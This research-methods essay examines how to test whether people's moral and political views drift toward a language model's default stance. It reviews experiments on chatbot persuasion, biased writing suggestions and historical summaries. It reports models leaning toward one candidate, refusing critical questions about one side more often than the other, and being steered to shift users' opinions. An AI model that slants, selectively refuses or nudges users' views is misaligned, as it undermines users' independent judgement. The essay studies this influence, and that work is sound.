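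The spread of ratings offers a rough check on whether the measured movement is real or just noise. Noise alone leaves the standard deviation unchanged, because the later ratings contain as much error as the first. Suppose the standard deviation starts at 20, with a reliability of 0.8. If the model really moved users 20% of the way toward its position, the standard deviation would fall to about 17. An index of 20% with no such fall would point to noise.

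A control group is a better safeguard because its ratings contain the same noise. The researcher calculates the control participants' movement toward the same reference position and subtracts it from the users' movement. If users cover 32% of the distance and controls cover 20%, the difference is 12 percentage points. Error in the first ratings also makes real movement look smaller. When the model's position is at the average, dividing the difference by the ratings' reliability gives a better estimate. With a reliability of 0.8, the estimate is 12/0.8, or 15% of the distance.

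Measuring apparent movement in the control group is safer than relying on the formula. In the study by Frantzi and colleagues, the control group's two ratings correlated at 0.94, which would imply apparent movement of 6% toward a model whose position is the group's average. But the slope between the two ratings was 1.02, which implies movement of −2%. The second ratings were slightly more spread out than the first, which cancelled the regression toward the mean.

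Repeated baselines remove the problem at its source. Suppose users rate the items twice before they meet the model, giving x₁ and x₂. The researcher can take the distance from one and the change from the other:

index = Σ (y − x₂) · (m − x₁) / Σ (m − x₂) · (m − x₁),

where the sums run over users. As long as the errors in x₁ and x₂ are unrelated, noise no longer pushes the result in either direction. The two baselines should be at least several days apart, since people who remember their first answer may repeat it, error included. Averaging the two baselines is simpler but only halves the error variance, and so leaves an apparent movement of about 11% where a single baseline would give 20%.

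### Reflection, events and expectations

Real changes of mind can also have causes other than the model's influence. If most people who think hard about a question end up on the same side, and the model's default stance is on that side, reflection alone will look like drift toward the model.

To rule this out, control participants should reflect on the same items for as long as the users do, perhaps by writing answers to fixed neutral questions. The control group in the study by Frantzi and colleagues partly meets this requirement, because those participants put their views on feminism into words. But they made only a short recording, while the others talked for ten minutes. Hewitt and colleagues conclude from their experiment that independent thinking about the issue doesn't explain the changes they found. Their travel chats don't support that conclusion, since people planning a holiday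 aren't thinking about tax reform. The chats do rule out that any conversation with a chatbot would have had the same effect.

News and social trends shift everyone's views, so a control group that answers on the same dates will show their influence. Repeated baselines also help. If support for assisted dying was already rising by two points a month before the study, a six-point rise over three months matches the existing trend.

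Control groups also show how much individuals' answers change by chance. In Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025), a study of ordinary people trying to persuade each other, a control group of 500 people answered the questions twice without seeing a message. About 30% of the persuasion attempts succeeded. In about another 11%, the recipient moved the other way, which was no more than measurement error could produce. If error moves as many people toward a message as away from it, some of the successes were also due to error.

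Random assignment to models with opposed stances gives the strongest evidence that the stance itself matters. Suppose users start at 50 on average. After three months, the control group is at 55, users of a model whose stance is 80 are at 59, and users of a model whose stance is 20 are at 51. Events and reflection can explain the control group's five-point gain, but not the eight-point gap between the two groups of users.

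The same comparison can separate the effect of a model's stance from the general effect of talking to a model. Relative to the control group, participants in the feminism study moved by −0.96 points when the model maintained that feminism had not gone far enough and by +0.38 when it maintained that feminism had gone too far. The effect of the assigned stance is half the difference between these figures, or 0.67 points. Their average, −0.29, is a shift toward "not far enough" that occurred whichever side the model took, and it is close to the −0.37 among people whose model had no assigned stance.

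Frantzi and colleagues take that last shift as a sign of the model's lean. They may well be right, but without an earlier measurement of GPT-4o's position on feminism, treating the shift as evidence of drift toward it would be circular. The general shift could also come from something else the conversations had in common, such as participants' reluctance to seem sexist after discussing the subject aloud.

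That reluctance is one example of users reporting what seems expected of them. Using models with opposed stances doesn't remove this problem, because if participants guess that the researchers want them to agree with the chatbot, each group will move toward its own model. Frantzi and colleagues placed questions about social media and climate change beside the one about feminism, which made the purpose less obvious, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate changed opinions from social desirability.

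A delayed follow-up helps distinguish real changes in moral views from polite agreement, especially if it appears to be part of an unrelated survey. Someone who agreed out of politeness has little reason to keep it up weeks later. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a control agent. The shifts were larger two weeks later than right after the conversation, and participants hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them, so politeness is an unlikely explanation. The persuading chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and regression to the mean would move ratings in the same directions. But ratings of the control scenarios didn't change, so regression to the mean can't account for the result.

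A change that fades before the follow-up is harder to interpret. The user may never have changed their mind, or may have changed it and then changed it back. People who disliked the model may also have stopped using it by then, so the analysis should compare everyone assigned to each group, including those who stopped.

### When the model gives good reasons

A user may also move toward the model's position because they learned something true and relevant from it. Someone who opposes a bill on assisted dying because they think it lets patients act on impulse might drop the objection after learning that the bill requires a waiting period. No control group can rule out this explanation, because giving people information is one way models influence them.

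Some writers would not call this movement drift, or at least would not worry about it. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford welcomes the finding that models' persuasive effect depends mainly on how much information they give. On this view, models change minds as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments, and users are right to respond to good reasons.

A model that offers only good reasons can still affect what users conclude by selecting which reasons they hear, as in the search for reflective equilibrium. If users of one model hear five sound arguments for assisted dying and users of another hear five against it, what they end up believing depends on which company's model they chose. That seems a good reason to count the movement as drift, as the definition used here does, and to ask separately whether it is justified.

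Hewitt and colleagues offer one way to judge whether a model's influence on its users is legitimate, which is to compare it with the effect of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about a set of proposals, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the same questions again. If people shift the same way after talking to a model, this is some evidence that its influence is legitimate. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts after model conversations were positively related to the shifts in earlier deliberative polls, both for national policy (p = 0.02) and for rules about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such relationship.

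This standard has limits, several of which Hewitt and colleagues point out. Similar shifts can come from different processes, the experts who write briefing materials also have to choose what to include, and a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. The method also needs a poll of a random sample of citizens who have deliberated on each item, and nobody has run one on a question such as whether a man should pay for his brother's degree.

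A crossover design would test more directly how much the models' reasons contribute to users' movement. After the main follow-up, each group switches to the model with the opposite stance. Suppose the groups started at 50 and moved to 58 and 42. If both end up near 54 after the switch, the order in which they used the models made little difference, and the two models' arguments taken together support a modest move upward. If they stay at 57 and 43, the first model had a lasting effect that the second model's reasons did not undo.

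### How many users and how many models

In one of the experiments in the next section, the groups differed by 0.14 standard deviations. If moral ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 3.5 points out of 100. Detecting an effect this small takes a large study.

With n people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of finding the effect with the usual 5% threshold, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

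n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.14² = 800.

The study therefore needs about 800 people per group, or 2,400 in total for a control group and two groups using models with opposed stances. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

Adjusting for people's first ratings can reduce these sample sizes. If the first and later ratings correlate at ρ, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.8 would cut 800 people to about 290, provided that the 0.14 is in standard deviations of the ratings before adjustment. This is why an experiment with about 150 people per group, such as the one by Frantzi and colleagues, could detect fairly small shifts. Over months the correlation will be weaker, so the adjustment will reduce the required sample less.

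People who are assigned a model but don't use it reduce the average effect. In one part of the forecasting experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, participants had to type a short code to see an AI's advice, and they obtained it in only 20% to 51% of rounds, depending on the code's length and the time limit. If half of the people assigned to a chatbot never discuss moral questions with it, the average effect is halved and each group needs 3,200 people to detect it.

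Adding users makes the estimate for one model more precise, but it doesn't show whether other models have the same effect. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between models. If a study compares n users of each of M models with n controls per model, the standard error of the average effect is

SE = √[τ²/M + 2/(M × n)].

If τ = 0.10, the standard error with one model and 800 users is 0.11. Raising the number of users to 80,000 lowers it only to 0.10, because the first term doesn't depend on n. Spreading the original 800 users over eight models lowers it to 0.06. Researchers also can't estimate τ from a single model, so they can't tell how far the result applies to other models.

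Hewitt and colleagues found no overall difference in effect between their six models, which could mean that τ is small. But they compared the models within each of 12 topics, with only about 43 people per model per topic, so they could easily have missed moderate differences.

To test for drift, the models also need different reference positions. If six chatbots all favour assisted dying, the predicted movement is the same for all their users, and any trend that raised support among chatbot users would fit all six predictions. Since commercial models tend to share their stances, a researcher may have to choose items on which they differ, or train versions of one model to express opposing views. Using versions of one model would keep style and knowledge roughly constant, but the study would still need the unmodified model to measure the effect of its default stance.

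## Experiments on whether people move toward a model's views

In most experiments on whether language models change people's minds, researchers tell the model which side to take. Testing the influence of a default stance requires letting the model express its own views, and few researchers have done so. In the experiment closest to a test for drift, researchers measured the models' positions and then let the models talk normally. Participants did not detectably move toward those positions.

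### Default summaries of historical events

A model can convey a view through its choice of facts and emphasis, even to people who never ask for its opinion. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,912 people in the United States, reported in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. Each participant read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a 1968 student campaign for university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

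The researchers randomly assigned each reader to one of four sources for the summaries. After each summary, readers gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them over the two events.

| Source of the summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
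|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

For the default summaries, the researchers told GPT-4o only to write as a historian and teacher. For the two slanted versions, they also gave it political opinions drawn from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries shifted readers' opinions roughly half as far as the deliberately liberal ones did.

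Everyone read a summary before answering the questions, so GPT-4o may have moved readers to the left, Wikipedia may have moved them to the right, or both. The two default texts may have differed in style or detail as well as in framing. Shu and colleagues inferred GPT-4o's lean from the framing of its summaries, which was also liberal for a range of similar events and under a simpler prompt. They didn't have GPT-4o answer the readers' questions, so its lean can be used to predict the direction of movement but doesn't provide the distance needed to calculate a movement index.

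The difference of 0.14 standard deviations is also close to the smallest the experiment could detect. With about 480 readers per source, the standard error is √(2/480), or 0.065 standard deviations, so the difference is just over two standard errors. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no clear effect on any group. If the groups were the same size, each comparison would have a standard error of about 0.11 and detect a true effect of 0.14 only about one time in four, so the lack of clear effects within groups doesn't contradict the overall result. But a Bayesian analysis gave moderate support for no effect in each group, which makes the overall difference less convincing.

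### Models asked for their own opinion

An older experiment used conversations about the 2024 US presidential election, when Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) first established which candidate the models favoured. They had 18 models vote 100 times each, and 16 chose Biden every time. The models also refused to answer 36% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 17% of those about Trump's.

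Next, 695 registered voters each had a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo. They divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among people with no preference, but stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters. Thirty-six people changed their vote, and Biden's lead in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. If the models are placed at 100 on the basis of their votes, the average voter moved 1.6 of the 49.2 points toward them, or about 3%.

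The researchers didn't tell the models whom to support, so the lean was the models' own. But the system prompt required every reply to include the model's "own subjective thoughts" on the two candidates' policies, which forces the engagement rate up to nearly 100% and is far from ordinary use. The experiment shows what may happen when a model keeps volunteering its opinion. A model that usually stays neutral would probably have less effect.

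Users of the three models moved 1.5 to 2.3 points further toward Biden than a control group of 240 people who wrote about the candidates without a model. The researchers collected most of the control data on different days from the conversations, so they didn't assign people to the two groups at random. This is less of a problem because they measured each person's change within a single session. Participants may still have felt some pressure to agree with a chatbot that had just given its opinion.

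It is also unclear how much of the change came from the models' lean. GPT-4 Turbo favoured Biden least in the conversations but had the largest estimated effect, although the three estimates were too imprecise to rank. Among people with no preference, Llama 3 favoured Biden most and moved them furthest, but there were only 66 such people across all three models. Afterwards, participants also felt slightly warmer toward both candidates, as they might after any conversation that mentions each one's strengths.

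### Measuring the models before testing their users

In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured models' positions topic by topic and then tested whether people moved toward them. The researchers first gave dozens of models 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 US voters. They told each model to pretend to be a voter and answer "support" or "oppose", then placed models and voters on the same left–right scale for each topic.

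For each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes), the researchers chose some of the most liberal and some of the most conservative models on that topic. On gun control, for instance, the liberal group included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the conservative group included Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the preregistered experiment, added in a 2026 revision, 1,523 people considered one proposal on each of the four topics. For each topic, a program randomly assigned each person to one of six conditions. In two, participants talked for three minutes with a liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning model told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. In another two, the researchers told the models to argue for the side they leaned toward. In the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.5 presented both sides, and in the sixth there was no conversation. Participants then supported or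 opposed the proposal.

The table gives the odds of choosing the conservative side, divided by the odds among people who had the balanced conversation or none. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Model | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning, unsteered | 0.97 | 0.81 to 1.17 |
| Liberal-leaning, unsteered | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.19 |
| Conservative-leaning, steered | 2.16 | 1.74 to 2.67 |
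| Liberal-leaning, steered | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

Unsteered models had no detectable effect on whether people moved toward the model's side, while steering increased that movement by 10.6 percentage points. The paper's main result, a 3.5-point effect across all the models, therefore comes from the steered conversations. The 2025 version of the paper reported that people who discussed politics with a chatbot to get information were up to 5 points more likely to express its preferences, but the unsteered conversations in the newer experiment don't support this.

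The experiment was probably large enough to detect an effect like the one in the history study. A standard approximation converts a difference of d standard deviations into an odds ratio:

odds ratio = exp(πd/√3).

With d = 0.14, this gives 1.29 toward the liberal side, or 0.78 in the table's terms, which is below the range of 0.82 to 1.19 for unsteered liberal-leaning models. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked about different issues, and one used conversations while the other used texts.

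A comparison between liberal and conservative models could miss a pull they share. Aldahoul and colleagues found that about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, while about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The "conservative" models may therefore just have been less liberal than the others, and both groups could have moved people to the left. If they did, both unsteered rows would be below 1, but neither clearly is.

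The null result may mean that people ignored the models' views, or that the models didn't express them. Only 50% of the unsteered conversations ended on the model's measured side, compared with 60% of the steered ones. In a separate part of the study, five recent models answered 883 political prompts that real users had sent to ChatGPT, and judge models classified between 64% and 80% of each model's replies as neutral. If the experimental conversations were similar, many participants heard no clear view to move toward. Scoring the model's position in each transcript would show whether people moved when the model did take a side.

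The measured positions also aren't quite default stances as defined here, because the prompt asked the models to play a voter. Without that instruction, the models that still took positions mostly gave the same answers (average agreement was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Some models refused to take a position when asked to answer as a language model, which is closer to how people use them.

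The researchers also did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand. Random assignment makes the groups comparable anyway, but without those answers nobody can calculate how much of the distance to the model's position each person covered. In the feminism experiment described earlier, participants gave ratings before and after, but the researchers did not measure GPT-4o's own position. No published experiment seems to have measured both a model's default moral stance and its users' ratings before and after, let alone over several months.

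### Advice without a consistent direction

A model can influence individual users without causing drift if its advice has no consistent direction. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked the first public version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it, and the researchers kept three of each.

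The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents and showed each of them one of ChatGPT's answers with one of two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the second, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from "a moral advisor".

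In both dilemmas, people who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice changed the majority judgement. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference. Eighty per cent of participants said they would have made the same judgement without advice, but even these judgements differed according to the advice they had read.

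The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show whether both kinds of argument moved people or only one did. The analysis covers only the 767 participants (41%) who could later identify both their advisor and the advice. People who ignored the advice were probably more likely to forget it, so excluding those who forgot could make the advice look more influential than it was.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), the same researchers later tested whether the arguments mattered. Participants read either advice with an argument or only the recommendation, and the advice influenced judgements in both cases. People may use a recommendation to settle a hard choice, or they may guess that the researchers expect them to follow it. Whatever the reason, a model might influence a user with a bare verdict, so it is worth recording verdicts as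 well as arguments when measuring its stance.

### Models instructed to follow a moral theory

The study behind *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* gave GPT-4o instructions to reason from either deontological or utilitarian principles, and a validation test confirmed that it did. The researchers measured participants' moral inclinations with 20 dilemmas about causing harm. In ten of them, the harm produces a better overall outcome, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, so both theories reject it. If R₁ is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the theories agree and R₂ the share when they conflict, the standard formulas are

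utilitarian inclination: U = R₁ − R₂

deontological inclination: D = R₂ / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects nine of ten harmful acts when the theories agree and five of ten when they conflict has U = 0.4 and D = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. The formula for D divides by zero when U is 1, so the researchers excluded the few people who gave only utilitarian answers.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed each one with their assigned model a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, each in the direction of its model. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The experiment had no group without a model, but reflection or practice should have affected both groups equally, so neither can explain the gap.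 But people judged the same dilemmas every time, so they may have remembered their answers without changing how they reason about new cases.

The second experiment, with 274 people, added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, users of the deontological model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontological inclination, and users of the utilitarian model scored 0.67 higher on utilitarian inclination. Simply discussing the dilemmas with a model might have had some effect, but it wouldn't push the two groups toward different theories.

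Participants also rated 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. A statistical analysis linked the deontological model to less support for ten of the policies, through its effect on people's inclinations. The utilitarian model had no such indirect effect. The policy results are weaker evidence than the dilemma results, because the researchers randomised the model but not people's inclinations. Religious belief, for example, might make someone both more deontological and more opposed to euthanasia.

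### Models that oppose each user's first answer

In some experiments, the side the model argues depends on what the user thinks. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, described earlier, pushed ratings of immorality toward the middle of a nine-point scale. Initially low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 after a five-minute conversation and were 4.7 two weeks later. Initially high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The control conversations were about everyday topics, such as whether participants preferred cats or dogs.

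The average control rating hardly changed, but this alone does not rule out regression to the mean, because high and low control ratings could have moved toward the middle and cancelled out. The researchers therefore split the control ratings at 5. Neither half had changed right after the conversation, which is good evidence that the chatbot caused the immediate shift.

It is less certain that the effect lasted. Between the second rating and the follow-up two weeks later, high ratings in the control group also fell, while the high ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap between the two sets of ratings, so at least some of the change seen at the follow-up would probably have happened without the chatbot. The researchers treat the steady ratings as a sign that persuasion lasted, but a better test would compare the change from the first rating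 to the follow-up in both groups.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) also showed people arguments against their first answers. They asked 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 to judge the two trolley dilemmas on a six-point scale. Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument for the other side and judged again. GPT-4o had written the arguments in advance, with instructions to oppose one answer or the other.

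About 32% of participants switched sides on diverting the trolley and 37% on pushing the stranger. Older adults switched more often (39% and 41%, compared with 23% and 32% of younger adults), but the overall age difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Older adults who switched on pushing the stranger tended to have lower scores on cognitive tests. Experience with language models could also explain the age difference, since 84% of the younger adults had used one before, compared with only 12% of the older adults.

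Without a control group, nobody knows how many people would have switched if the researchers had just asked again. A change from 3 to 4 on the scale counts as switching sides, so a small change of mind or a careless answer could qualify. The experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer and had them read the opposing argument aloud, which may have suggested that a change was expected.

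Both experiments show that people can revise moral judgements after a short exchange. But a model that opposes every user has no fixed position for them to move toward, so neither experiment provides much evidence on whether users drift toward a model's views.

### Biased writing suggestions

Writing assistants can influence people's views without discussing the issue with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, while others saw autocomplete suggestions from a model that the researchers had told to favour one side.

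Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that, after writing, people who had seen the model's autocomplete suggestions were almost half a point closer to its side on a five-point scale than people who had written alone. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

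The control group wrote about the same issues, so reflection alone can't explain the result. The suggestions also moved people more than ready-made arguments did. People may come to believe what they have written, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Those people chose not to accept any, so they may differ from the control group. But they probably disagreed with the assistant more than most, which should have made the shift look smaller.

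Some participants may also have wanted their ratings to match their essays, and their opinions could have later returned to what they were before. The result still matters for drift because a writing assistant can show someone suggestions with the same slant many times a day. The next step would be to measure the slant of an ordinary assistant's default suggestions and test whether they have a similar but smaller effect.

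### Repeated conversations

In all these experiments, people used a model in a single session, and the longest follow-up came about two weeks later. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade, as the effects of campaign advertisements typically do within days or weeks. But people use the same assistant repeatedly, so later conversations could renew a small shift or add to it.

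How often this happens would depend on the topic. Someone who asks a chatbot about family conflicts every week would often hear its views on them, but might never ask about tax policy.

If the shifts don't build up, a test for drift may have to detect a very small change. For example, if moral ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a 1-point shift is 0.04 standard deviations. By the formula in the previous section, detecting it would take about 9,800 people per group, or about 3,500 if first and later ratings correlate at 0.8.
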